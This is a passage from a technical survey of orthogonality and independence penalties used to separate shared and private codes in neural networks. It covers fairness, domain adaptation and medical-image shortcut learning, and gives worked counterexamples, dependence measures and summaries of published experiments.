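For each shared coordinate, the product with the private code sums to zero over the four cases, so the difference loss is zero. Both groups have the same average shared code, and logistic regression on the shared code can do no better than a constant output. But multiplying the two shared coordinates gives $r \cdot rz = z$ in all four cases.

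An attacker can recover the attribute with just two ReLU units, because the attribute also equals $|r + rz| - 1$. A task classifier with one hidden layer could do the same and base its decisions on the attribute. This is why He and colleagues include nonlinear attackers when they test codes after linear erasure.

First-order independence, a term used in *Unsupervised discovery of the shared and private geometry in multi-view data* (Koukuntla, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2024), is stronger than zero covariance but weaker than full independence. It requires the average of one variable to be the same for every value of another. The paper illustrates how this differs from zero covariance with four points $(z, x)$, where $z$ is a single number: (−1, 1), (1, −1), (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). The covariance is zero, but $z$ determines $x$ exactly.

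For a protected attribute, the guarantee depends on which variable is averaged. Linear guardedness makes the average shared code the same in both groups, but the example with signs shows how much information about the attribute can remain. If the average of a two-valued attribute is instead the same for every shared code, then $P(z = 1 \mid h_c)$ is constant and the code is independent of the attribute. An ideal adversary estimates exactly this probability, so if its predictions are constant, the code contains no information about the attribute. An adversary with limited capacity or training can give constant predictions even when information remains.

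### Perpendicular codes that hold the same information

A penalty on the dot product $h_{c,i} \cdot h_{p,i}$ for each input $i$ has the same weakness as the earlier $H_c H_p^\top$ version. Let the shared code be $(a, b)$ and the private code be $(-b, a)$, the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. Their dot product is $-ab + ba = 0$ for every input, so the penalty is zero even though each code determines the other. The matrix loss is as high for this pair as for an unrotated copy, because rotating the private code does not change the Frobenius norm of $H_c^\top H_p$.

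Burns, Sarna and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding*, had trouble with a penalty on angles between codes. They trained an encoder to produce two codes of eight numbers each from images of handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. Ideally, one code would identify the digit and the other would record another property, such as the background. Each training label named a combination, such as one digit on one kind of background, but did not specify which code should record which property. The penalty sums the absolute cosines of the angles between the two kinds of code. Burns and colleagues point out that it can be low when one code is a rotation of the other, or when one is a random vector.

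Burns and colleagues found two degenerate outcomes when they tried to separate the digit from its location. In one run, linear classifiers on either code identified the digit 11.7% of the time and the location 12.6% of the time, close to chance for ten digits and eight locations. In another, classifiers on either code identified the location 99.7% of the time. The penalty did not prevent this duplication, though the accuracies don't show whether one code was a rotation of the other. Burns and colleagues suspect that location was much easier to learn than the digit.

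As a remedy, they randomly shuffled the coordinates of one code before computing the penalty, so that the encoder could not rely on their order. This improved accuracy when the aim was to separate digit from background, but the codes remained mixed. The digit could be identified from one code 88.0% of the time and from the other 82.2%. When each half of the representation was trained with its own labels, the figures were 97.3% and 11.7%. Only one of five reruns produced one code that was better for digits and another that was better for backgrounds, and the difference on backgrounds was 0.3 percentage points. The penalty compares the directions of individual codes, so these results are a reason for caution about that kind of loss but do not test the matrix version.

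### What a batch of 32 can measure

Even if a shared and a private coordinate are independent, their correlation in a batch of $n$ inputs has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.18 for the 32 images per domain that Bousmalis and colleagues use. A true correlation of 0.1 is therefore indistinguishable from noise in a single batch. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 takes about 400 inputs, and reaching 0.01 takes about 10,000.

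Averaging over many batches does not remove the problem entirely, because the loss squares each covariance, and squared errors cannot cancel. Let $V_c$ and $V_p$ be the total variances of the coordinates in each code. If the codes are independent, the expected loss, measured on the batch covariance $\hat C$, is

$$E\left\|\hat C\right\|_F^2 = \frac{V_c V_p}{n-1}.$$

Training can reduce this quantity by making the codes vary less, even though there is no overlap to remove. Dividing each code by its length keeps the total variances near 1, which removes most of this incentive and leaves the loss with a floor. In the released version, that floor is 0.0033, the value calculated earlier for two unrelated codes of 100 numbers.

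A loss of exactly zero is often impossible in a small batch. In a batch of 32 examples, each coordinate is a column of 32 numbers, and the loss is zero only if every shared column is perpendicular to every private one. This requires the ranks of the two code matrices, meaning the numbers of independent directions in which they vary, to add up to at most 32. Centring removes one dimension and lowers the limit to 31, so codes with ranks of 15 and 16 could still reach zero. Two codes of 100 coordinates that vary freely would each have rank 31, so they could not reach zero even if they were independent.

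Small groups are also a problem when a single private encoder is used for everyone. If 5% of people belong to a group, about one in five random batches of 32 contains no members of it. In those batches, a coordinate that records only membership is constant, so centring removes it from the loss. Larger batches or sampling by group would help.

Zero overlap on the entire training set would still not prove zero overlap for new people. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, describe a similar problem in methods that make codes from two views of the same item agree. With a finite training set, sufficiently flexible networks can assign each item an arbitrary, distinct code and still recover the original from it. Agreement and reconstruction are then perfect, but the codes need not reflect anything the views share. Encoders that memorise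 their training data could similarly satisfy a difference loss without separating shared from private information.

### When zero covariance does mean independence

If the shared and private coordinates are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance between the two codes implies that they are independent, because means and covariances determine the whole distribution. The shared code then contains no information about any attribute that is a function of the private code, even a nonlinear one. The difference loss would therefore prevent any probe from recovering such an attribute from the shared code.

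Even if every coordinate is Gaussian on its own, codes with zero covariance can still share information. Let the private code be a Gaussian number $g$ with average zero, and let the shared code be $rg$, where $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. The shared code is also Gaussian, and the covariance is zero. But the two numbers always have the same absolute value, so an attribute that depends only on whether $g$ is far from zero can be determined exactly from the shared code.

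Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, use the Gaussian case in a method for making image classifiers resist small malicious changes. They assume that a network's internal representation is Gaussian with covariance $M$. Linear maps $W_c$ and $W_s$ extract the image's content and its style, and the two are independent if

$$W_c M W_s^\top = 0.$$

Whether perpendicular projections give uncorrelated codes depends on the covariance of the representation. Suppose the representation has two coordinates with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and $W_c = (1, 0)$ takes the first as the content code. Then $W_s = (0, 1)$ is perpendicular to $W_c$, but the style code it gives has covariance 0.5 with the content code. $W_s = (1, -2)$ is not perpendicular to $W_c$, but it gives a covariance of $1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$.

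The Gaussian assumption is hard to defend for the codes in a fairness system. ReLU outputs cannot be Gaussian because they are never negative. A private code that records a two-valued attribute exactly cannot be Gaussian either, since one of its linear combinations takes only two values. The Gaussian result therefore cannot apply in the setting where the linear guarantee applies exactly.

### Recovering the true shared and private factors

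A stronger hope is that training will recover the real shared and private factors behind the data. Results about when this must happen are called identifiability results. Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, prove one for items that come in two views, such as a picture and a sound recording of the same thing. View $k$ combines a common factor $u$ with a private factor $v_k$:

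$$x_k = g_k(u, v_k), \qquad k = 1, 2.$$

The proof requires $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ to be independent and each $g_k$ to be smooth and invertible. The encoders must also be invertible, and the shared codes from the two views must be as strongly correlated as possible. The numbers of shared and private dimensions must be known, and the amount of data must be infinite. Under these conditions, each shared code is an invertible function of $u$ alone, so it contains all of the common factor and no private information.

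That result does not depend on orthogonality. At the optimum, the shared codes from views 1 and 2 are equal. If $v_1$ varies while $u$ and $v_2$ stay fixed, the code from view 2 cannot change. The code from view 1 therefore cannot change either, so it does not depend on $v_1$. Karakasis and Saad likewise note in their review that matching the views and keeping the encoders invertible is enough to recover the common factor.

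Recovering the private factor requires a further condition. Lyu and colleagues prove that the private code is an invertible function of $v_k$ alone if it is also independent of the shared code. Zero covariance between the codes is not enough. For example, suppose the common factor $u$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the shared code is $u$, and the private code is $v_k + u^2$. The two codes together determine both factors and have covariance $E[u^3] = 0$, but the private code mixes $v_k$ with $u$.

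Hiding a protected attribute rarely fits these assumptions. The theorem requires two views of each item that share the task information but vary independently in the attribute, such as the same message written separately in two dialects. Domain separation networks don't use such pairs, and most fairness datasets don't contain them. The factors must also be independent, and they aren't when the attribute is correlated with the task label, as in Elazar and Goldberg's skewed tweets. The identifiability result therefore gives little support for using a difference loss on unpaired data about people.

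### Penalties that reach zero only under independence

Several measures of dependence can replace the covariance in the difference loss. One is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Like the MMD, it uses a kernel, here to build a matrix $K$ of similarities between all pairs of shared codes and a matrix $L$ for the private codes. With $J$ as the matrix that subtracts averages, its estimate from $n$ inputs is

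$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K J L J).$$

If the similarity is the dot product, then $K = H_c H_c^\top$ and $L = H_p H_p^\top$, and the formula becomes $\|H_c^\top J H_p\|_F^2 / n^2$. The centred difference loss is therefore HSIC with linear kernels, up to a scale factor. With Gaussian kernels, which measure similarity as a smoothly decreasing function of distance, the population value of HSIC is zero only if the codes are independent.

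Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution is from what independence would give:

$$I(h_c; h_p) = E\left[\log\frac{p(h_c, h_p)}{p(h_c)\,p(h_p)}\right].$$

Mutual information is zero only under independence, but the probability densities of a network's codes are not known, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information or use a bound. Burns and colleagues tried to minimise a lower bound on the mutual information between their two codes, but a low value of a lower bound does not prove that the mutual information is low.

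Distance correlation starts from the distances between all pairs of shared codes and the distances between the corresponding private codes. After subtracting row and column averages from both tables, which gives $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\mathrm{dCor} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2 \,\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}}.$$

It ranges from 0 to 1. For codes with finite average length, its population value is zero only under independence.

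Lyu and colleagues use maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of one code can have with any function of the other:

$$\max_{\phi,\,\tau}\ \mathrm{Corr}\left(\phi(h_c), \tau(h_p)\right).$$

In their implementation, two extra networks represent $\phi$ and $\tau$ and are trained to increase the correlation, while the encoders are trained to reduce it. They consider this easier to train on small batches than HSIC. Like an adversary, the extra networks may miss a relationship, which makes the measured correlation too low.

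In the example with the shared code $(r, rz)$ and the private code $z$, the difference loss is zero but these measures are not. Their scales differ, so their values should be compared with zero rather than with each other.

| Measure | Value for the four cases |
|---|---|
| Centred difference loss | 0 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernels of width $\sqrt 2$ | 0.032 |
| Distance correlation | 0.53 |
| Mutual information | 1 bit |
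| Maximal correlation | 1 |

Whether HSIC is useful in practice can depend on the kernel's width. Increasing the width from $\sqrt 2$ to 10 reduces the value in the table to about one millionth, because a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one at these distances. Small batches are still a problem, because this HSIC estimate, like distance correlation, is usually above zero even for independent codes.

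All of these penalties are still zero when the private code is empty. Independence between the codes protects the attribute only if the private code determines the attribute, though that relationship no longer has to be linear. Koukuntla and colleagues raise a related objection to the method of Lyu and colleagues. If the private information has two independent parts, the shared code can contain one and the private code the other. The codes are then independent, so the penalty is zero, but the shared code still contains private information. Exact agreement between views would rule this out, but in practice training balances agreement against reconstruction, and keeping the extra information improves reconstruction.

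Their own method reconstructs each view using the shared code from the other view. For example, the shared code for a recording from one brain region comes only from a second region, so it cannot contain anything private to the first. This method also needs two views. With one view and known group labels, a designer can apply HSIC, distance correlation or mutual information to the shared code and the attribute. A population value of zero then means that the shared code is independent of the attribute, regardless of the private code.

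Reaching independence without destroying useful information may still be hard. *LEACE* reports that earlier kernel-based erasure methods protected against the kernel used to fit them but did not generalise well to others. It conjectures that removing an attribute from existing codes so that no nonlinear attacker can recover it, while preserving the other information, is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a code could contain the attribute in encrypted form, so that the two were dependent but no practical probe would find the attribute.

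### Independence given the task label

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, define a nonlinear version of orthogonality that does not use covariance. Two variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are orthogonal in their sense if they meet two requirements:

1. A smooth, invertible map turns the pair $(Z_1, Z_2)$ into the input, so together they preserve all its information.
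2. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent among inputs with the same task label $y$.

Re-encoding either variable with a smooth, invertible function does not change whether the two are independent. Zero covariance is less robust, since a nonlinear change to one code can make it correlated with the other.

For fairness, Xu and colleagues let $Z_1$ be the protected attribute. A classifier that uses only $Z_2$ then satisfies equalized odds, because its predictions are independent of the group once the true label is fixed. They construct this classifier without finding $Z_2$. Let $w_x$ be the probability of a positive label given the whole input, and $w_1$ the probability given only the group. If positive and negative labels are equally common, the corrected odds are

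$$\frac{w_2}{1 - w_2} = \frac{w_x}{1 - w_x} \bigg/ \frac{w_1}{1 - w_1}.$$

Suppose an ordinary classifier gives a tweet a 90% chance of being positive (odds of 9), and 80% of tweets in the tweet's dialect are positive (odds of 4). Dividing 9 by 4 gives corrected odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69%. If only 20% of tweets in the dialect were positive, the same 90% score would be corrected to 97%.

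The proof assumes that a suitable $Z_2$ exists and that both probabilities are exact. With trained classifiers on the Adult dataset of census records, the correction reduced Xu and colleagues' measure of unequal odds between men and women from 0.20 to 0.12, while accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.6%.

The correction changes predictions but not the network's codes, so it does not protect codes that an organisation releases. Releasing $Z_2$ would not always hide the group either. On Elazar and Goldberg's skewed tweets, a $Z_2$ that reveals the sentiment would let an attacker infer the dialect.

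## Experiments that measured task accuracy

Most experiments with the difference loss measured how well a classifier performed its task, not what information could be recovered from the shared code. When researchers removed the loss from a working model, performance usually fell slightly. This supports using the loss to adapt a classifier to new data, but it is only weak evidence that the loss removes information from the shared code.

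### The 2016 image tasks

Bousmalis and colleagues trained models on labelled source images and tested them on target images in four pairings: MNIST to MNIST-M, computer-generated digits to photographs of house numbers, house numbers to MNIST, and synthetic traffic signs to real German ones. The table gives the percentage of target images that each model classified correctly. The full model uses an adversary as its similarity loss.

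| Model | MNIST to MNIST-M | Synthetic digits to house numbers | House numbers to MNIST | Synthetic to real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.6 | 86.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| Adversary alone | 77.4 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 92.9 |
| Full model without difference loss | 80.26 | 89.21 | 80.54 | 91.89 |
| Full model | 83.23 | 91.22 | 82.78 | 93.01 |
| Trained on labelled target images | 98.7 | 92.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

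Setting the difference weight $\beta$ to zero lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points. Without the difference loss, the model still had private encoders and a decoder, which the adversary-only model lacked, yet it was less accurate than the adversary-only model on two of the four tasks. On those two tasks, the extra networks helped only when combined with the difference loss. From house numbers to MNIST, by contrast, the full model beat the adversary-only model by 12.1 points, and the model without the difference loss still beat it by 9.8.

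Other changes to the model had effects of similar size. Replacing the reconstruction loss with ordinary mean squared error reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points.

The published results have no error bars. Sampling error is small on the two largest test sets, with a standard error below 0.2 points for 26,032 house numbers and 37,929 traffic signs. However, the results don't include how much accuracy varies when training is repeated from different random weights. When Bousmalis and colleagues reran the adversarial method, their results differed from the originally published ones by 0.7 to 4.3 points. Differences in tuning may explain part of that, but the gaps are as large as the effect of the difference loss. Still, the loss helped on all four tasks, which makes it less likely that chance alone explains the gains.

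Tuning may also have favoured the full model over the ablated one. The full model's loss weights came from the search described earlier, which used labelled target images. For the ablation, Bousmalis and colleagues describe setting $\beta$ to zero in their best model and mention no new search for the remaining weights. All the methods they compared were tuned on labelled target images, so the ranking is reasonably fair, but a user without target labels should expect lower accuracy.

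A fifth test used 11 objects, with computer renderings as the source and real photographs as the target. With the adversary alone, the model recognised the object 99.90% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model. The full model reduced the average error in estimating the object's orientation from 56.6 to 53.3 degrees, still far from the 6.5 degrees of a model trained on real photographs. This test did not include an ablation of the difference loss.

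### Reviews, noisy speech and video

Later studies applied the design to other kinds of data, often adding several components at once. Liu, Qiu and Huang (2017), in *Adversarial Multi-task Learning for Text Classification*, treated sentiment classification for 16 kinds of review as 16 tasks. In their model, a shared recurrent network reads every review, each task also has a private network, and the classifier receives the outputs of both. The word "infantile" is a complaint in a film review but neutral in a review of a baby product, so the shared network should not learn to treat it as negative.

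Average error was 18.0% for networks trained on one task at a time and 14.9% for the shared and private networks together. Adding an adversary and the difference loss reduced it to 13.9%. Liu and colleagues added the two losses at the same time, so this last one-point drop cannot be divided between them, although they credit it to adversarial learning. Error fell in 14 of the 16 tasks, but each task had only 400 test reviews, so one point on a single task is four reviews. They also write that this difference loss worked better than the many alternatives they tried, but they give no figures.

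In a second experiment, they trained on 15 tasks, froze the shared encoder, and trained a new output layer for the remaining task. Average error fell from 15.6% to 14.7% when the encoder came from the model with both extra losses. This setup is closer to releasing codes for others to use, because the new classifier receives only the shared code. The experiment still measures only how useful the code is, and doesn't test whether someone could tell which kind of review the code came from.

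Meng, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Adaptation with Domain Separation Networks for Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted a speech recogniser from clean recordings (the source) to noisy ones (the target) made on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions. On real noisy recordings, the word error rate was 29.44% without adaptation, 27.16% with an adversary alone and 24.15% with a domain separation network.

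About half of that last improvement depends on where the shared code is in the network. The adversary-only system used the fourth hidden layer, while the best domain separation network used the seventh. When both used the fourth layer, the domain separation network's error rate ranged from 25.75% to 27.74%, depending on the adversary's weight. The lowest rate was about 5% below the adversary-only system's in relative terms, instead of 11%, and the highest was above it. Meng and colleagues compared 45 combinations of layer and weight on the same recordings they used to report their results, which probably makes the best figure too optimistic.

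They did not test removing the difference loss while keeping the private encoders and decoder. They conclude that extracting private codes makes the shared code significantly more independent of the recording conditions, but they report only word error rates, which do not measure that independence.

Hazarika, Zimmermann and Poria (2020), in *MISA*, came closer to isolating the loss. Their system judges sentiment or humour from a speaker's words, voice and face. A shared encoder processes all three signals, each signal also has a private encoder, and the classifier uses all six codes. They retrained their best models with the difference loss switched off:

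| Model | Sentiment error, MOSI | Sentiment error, MOSEI | Humour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.783 | 0.555 | 70.6% |
| Without difference loss | 0.824 | 0.565 | 69.3% |
| No shared and private codes | 0.810 | 0.568 | 69.2% |

MOSI and MOSEI are collections of online videos with sentiment scores from −3 to 3, and the humour data come from TED talks. The difference loss helped on all three datasets. Without it, splitting the codes into shared and private parts gave almost no benefit and did some harm on MOSI, similar to the results on two of the 2016 tasks. However, MISA's loss also penalises overlap between the private codes of different signals, so the ablation removes both kinds of penalty. The table also has no error bars.

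Removing the reconstruction loss mattered less, raising the error on MOSI only to 0.794. Hazarika and colleagues suggest that the private encoders still learned useful information because the classifier used their codes. They add that this would not happen if predictions came only from the shared codes. A system meant to hide a protected attribute predicts only from the shared codes, so the task loss cannot keep its private codes informative.

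### Low overlap without the penalty

Even when a trained model has little overlap between its codes, the difference loss may not be the cause. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trained a model on pairs of images of the same handwritten digit. One image was rotated by a random angle and the other had random noise, so the digit's identity was the only thing they had in common. To measure overlap between the shared codes and the private codes for one view, they used an orthogonality score:

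$$\frac{\left\|H_p^\top H_c\right\|_F^2}{\left\|H_p\right\|_F^2 \left\|H_c\right\|_F^2}.$$

Dividing by the sizes of the codes prevents a model from improving its score by shrinking them. Wang and colleagues computed the score for the whole validation set after each pass through the training data. Dropout lowered the score for both views even though the training objective had no orthogonality penalty. They also tried the penalty from domain separation networks and report that dropout worked better, but they give no figures for the comparison.

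Their explanation is that dropout forces each coordinate to be useful when others are missing. Without it, the model can learn to reconstruct the image from the private code alone. An experimenter who finds little overlap between the two codes after adding a difference loss therefore needs to compare the result with the same network trained without the loss.

The score for two nearly identical codes is 1 only if the codes vary in a single direction, though Wang and colleagues state it without this condition. For an exact copy with $d$ uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, the score is $1/d$. With 30 coordinates, the size of their private codes, such a copy would score only 0.03.

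They tested the shared codes by training a linear classifier to recognise the digit from them. Its error was 2.4%, compared with 3.0% when the model had no private codes. They did not test whether the rotation angle, which belongs in the private code, could still be read from the shared one.

### A different penalty for several target domains

Gholami, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation*, considered orthogonality too weak to remove redundancy and keep the private codes of different domains apart. Their co-authors included Bousmalis. They replaced the difference loss with an objective based on mutual information. They considered the mutual information between the two codes too hard to compute, so they used the information each code contains about the domain label $d$, and trained the encoders to increase

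$$I(d; h_p) - I(d; h_c).$$

A domain classifier estimates both terms. The private encoder learns to make the domain easy to predict, and the shared encoder learns to make it hard. Unlike the difference loss, this objective directly penalizes domain information in the shared code.

They tested their method on all 12 pairings of four digit collections. On average, it classified 75.2% of target images correctly, compared with 72.4% for domain separation networks. But it trained on three target collections at once, while each domain separation network trained on one. When they trained their method on one target at a time, its average was 71.1%, slightly below that of domain separation networks. On photographs of faces from different angles, the one-target version outperformed domain separation networks by about 2.5 points on average.

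With several targets, the advantage was much larger. A domain separation network with a private encoder for each domain averaged 67.1% on the digits, about eight points below the new method. Gholami and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the older model has more parameters and that their own method also trains the task classifier on unlabelled target images. Because of these differences, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from replacing the penalty.

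Their ablations do not settle this either. Removing the whole domain objective reduced accuracy by about 22% on average, but doing so also removed the pressure to make the shared codes of different domains alike. Removing only the private encoder reduced accuracy by about 2%.

### Accurate predictions from a revealing code

Suppose a network classifies digits well in both MNIST and MNIST-M, and its shared code gains one extra coordinate, equal to +1 for images from MNIST and −1 for images from MNIST-M. A classifier that gives this coordinate a weight of zero makes the same predictions as before, but a probe can identify the source of every image. Target accuracy can therefore be high however much domain information the code contains. The information lowers target accuracy only when the classifier relies on it in a way that fails on the target data.

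A clean reconstruction from the shared code is also weak evidence that the code has lost an attribute. Let $b$ be the brightness of an image's background, and suppose one shared coordinate contains $0.01b$ while the matching private coordinate contains $0.99b$. The decoder adds the codes and recovers $b$. Decoding only the shared code would give an almost black background, so the digit would appear neatly separated from it. Yet a probe could recover the brightness exactly by multiplying the shared coordinate by 100. Domain separation networks also train their decoder only on sums of shared and private codes, so its output for a shared code alone may not reliably show what that code contains.

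Hazarika et al. and Gholami et al. instead show t-SNE plots, which place similar codes close together. In both studies, the shared codes of different signals or domains mix after training. But a coordinate with a small range barely affects the distances between codes, so it can identify the domain without producing visible clusters.

Liu and colleagues list words to which individual units respond. In the model without the extra losses, shared units respond to "infantile" and "cheap". With the losses, they respond to general words such as "good" and "bad". These examples suggest that the losses better separate shared from private features, but a probe could still identify the task by combining many units that each carry a little information about it.

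None of the studies described so far in this section trained a new classifier on the frozen shared codes to predict the domain. The adversaries that several of them used during training do not count as such a test.

### Medical images: similar accuracy, different leakage

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) provides direct evidence that accuracy and leakage can diverge. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Müller and Berens's encoder returns four numbers, two for the task and two for the possible shortcut. In one test, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the possible shortcut was the patient's sex. In another, the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the possible shortcut was stroke thickness.

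They selected training images so that the task label and shortcut matched 95% of the time, then tested the classifiers on images where the relationship was reversed. They also tried to recover the shortcut from the task code, using test data in which the label and shortcut were unrelated. Their probe was a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the 30 most similar codes. Guessing would be right half the time. Rebalancing means showing the rarer combinations of label and shortcut more often during training.

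| Method | Digits: task AUC | Digits: thickness recovered | X-rays: task AUC | X-rays: sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 80% | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 84% | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.96 | 59% | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 64% | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 52% | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 48% | 0.85 | 52% |
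| MMD and rebalancing | 0.97 | 98% | 0.77 | 60% |

Methods with nearly equal task performance differed in how well they removed the protected attribute. For the X-rays, rebalancing alone performed almost as well as rebalancing with distance correlation, but the probe recovered the patient's sex 67% of the time with rebalancing alone and 54% with distance correlation added. For the digits, rebalancing with an MMD penalty reached an AUC of 0.97, but stroke thickness could still be recovered 98% of the time, more often than after ordinary training.

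The form of the MMD penalty may explain its poor result. Domain separation networks use MMD to make the shared codes of two domains similar. Müller and Berens apply it between the task code and the shortcut code, where it is lowest when the two have the same distribution. Two identical codes have the same distribution, so this penalty does not discourage duplication and may encourage it.

Distance correlation had a different problem, because its penalty works against the correct solution when the task label and the shortcut are correlated. If they match 95% of the time, their correlation is 0.9, so two codes that recorded them perfectly would be strongly dependent and would be penalised. Rebalancing removes this conflict. A difference loss would have the same problem, since it also penalises correlation. The mutual-information method did well even without rebalancing, though its estimator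 needed many extra training batches.

The benchmark does not include the difference loss, so its results cannot be used to rank the loss against these alternatives. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), a smaller forerunner, does not mention the loss in its summary either, listing only mutual information, distance correlation and adversarial classifiers. The 2026 results also come from one kind of probe on codes of two numbers, so recovery near 50% does not establish independence.

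Müller and Berens also varied how strongly stroke thickness was associated with the digit label. When thickness matched the label in up to 85% of training images, no method did much better than ordinary training, even on test images with the relationship reversed. At 98%, the best methods improved AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. Task performance is therefore a poor way to compare methods for removing a shortcut from a representation when the association is weaker.

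## An experiment that probed for the attribute with one kind of classifier

Sarhan and colleagues tested their shared codes with probes on five datasets, and the probes usually scored close to what they could have scored without the code. Probe scores are more direct evidence about leakage than task accuracy is. However, the method has no difference loss, and its version of orthogonality cannot keep information out of the shared code, so the low scores must have another cause.

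### Two codes and an entropy term

The network first computes one set of features from the input. Two encoders then turn these features into a shared code $h_c$, which Sarhan and colleagues call the target code, and a private code $h_p$, which they call the sensitive or residual code. Each encoder outputs an average and a standard deviation for every coordinate, and the code is a random draw from that Gaussian distribution. One classifier predicts the task label from the shared code, and another predicts the attribute $z$ from the private code. The loss has four parts:

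$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{attr}} + \lambda_E L_E + \lambda_{OD} L_{OD}.$$

The first two are ordinary classification losses. $L_{\text{attr}}$ adjusts the private encoder and the attribute classifier but not the features that both encoders use. Sarhan explains in the doctoral thesis *Learning Transferable Descriptive Disentangled Representations* (2024) that this restriction is meant to limit the attribute information in those features.

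The entropy loss $L_E$ passes the shared code through the same attribute classifier and compares its output $q(z \mid h_c)$ with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every group the same probability:

$$L_E = \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid h_c)\,\|\,U\right).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Roy and Boddeti (2019) introduced the entropy term in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*. They objected that an ordinary adversary's loss depends only on the probability it gives to the true group. If there are three groups and the first is correct, the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same loss, but only the second gives every group the same probability. In a small test with four clusters of points, a new classifier recovered the attribute 63% of the time after training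 with the entropy term and 70% after training with the ordinary loss.

Sarhan and colleagues tried to make the two codes independent and the attribute classifier's output uniform on the shared code. Their formal definition of fairness is weaker than either aim. It requires $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, z)$, meaning that the prediction does not change with the group once the input $x$ is fixed. Any classifier that uses only $x$ satisfies this, even if $x$ contains a postal code that stands in for race.

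### Prior means in place of a matrix penalty

Orthogonality enters through $L_{OD}$, which compares the distribution of each code with a fixed Gaussian, called its prior. For codes of two numbers, the prior of the shared code has its centre at $m_c = (1, 0)$ and the prior of the private code at $m_p = (0, 1)$. These two vectors are perpendicular. If $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation that the encoder outputs for coordinate $i$, each code contributes

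$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[(\mu_i - m_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right].$$

The formula does not support the claim by Sarhan and colleagues that this implicitly forces the network to project the codes into orthogonal subspaces. The formula contains $\mu$ and $m$ only as a difference, so an encoder can add $m$ to every code and get the same value as it would with a prior centred on zero. A constant shift does not change the information in a code, and a classifier can undo it by adjusting its constants. This is a deduction from the printed formula, not a result that Sarhan and colleagues report.

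The term also never compares the two codes of the same input. Suppose the private code is a copy of the shared code with $(-1, 1)$ added. This moves its average from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, as the priors require, and $L_{OD}$ penalises both codes equally, even though each code determines the other. A centred difference loss would penalise this copy heavily, because it first subtracts the averages, and the priors separate the codes only by their averages.

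$L_{OD}$ can still reduce leakage in another way. Each code's contribution to $L_{OD}$, averaged over inputs, is an upper limit on the mutual information between the input and that code. Lowering it makes the codes noisier or less varied, which limits how much information of any kind they carry. Information that is necessary for the task can survive because losing it would raise the task loss, while information about the attribute may disappear if it doesn't help with the task. This effect would be the same if both priors were centred on zero.

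Sarhan describes the orthogonality as hard-coded in the prior means and suggests learning it instead, through a loss term that avoids trivial solutions. The difference loss can be used to learn orthogonality, but an empty private code is one of its trivial solutions.

### An attribute classifier that need not look for the attribute

In Roy and Boddeti's method, an adversary learns to predict the attribute from the code, and only the encoder learns to make the adversary's output uniform. Sarhan and colleagues instead minimise all four losses over all parameters at once, including the attribute classifier's. As printed, this objective trains the attribute classifier to predict the attribute from the private code and to give a uniform output on the shared code, so no part of the network learns to predict the attribute from the shared code.

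The classifier can therefore lower the entropy loss without any change to the shared code. The following codes show how, leaving out the random noise:

| Group $z$ | Private code | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

With groups of equal size, the averages are exactly the prior means, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. The second coordinate identifies the group in both codes. The first coordinate shows only which code it is, 0 for private and 1 for shared. A classifier with two ReLU units can give the score

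$$K\left[\max(0,\, b - a - 1) - \max(0,\, 1 - b - 2a)\right]$$

to a code $(a, b)$. The score is $K$ or $-K$ for the private codes, so with a large $K$ the classifier is confident and right. It is 0 for both shared codes, which means a probability of one half for each group. The attribute loss is then close to zero and the entropy loss is exactly zero, although a new probe could read the group from the shared code without error. With two people from each group, the centred difference loss for these codes would be 16.

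The different prior means make this outcome easier because they help the classifier tell the codes apart. $L_{OD}$ partly counteracts it by discouraging unneeded information in the shared code. A low entropy loss cannot show whether real training ends in this state, so that has to be tested another way.

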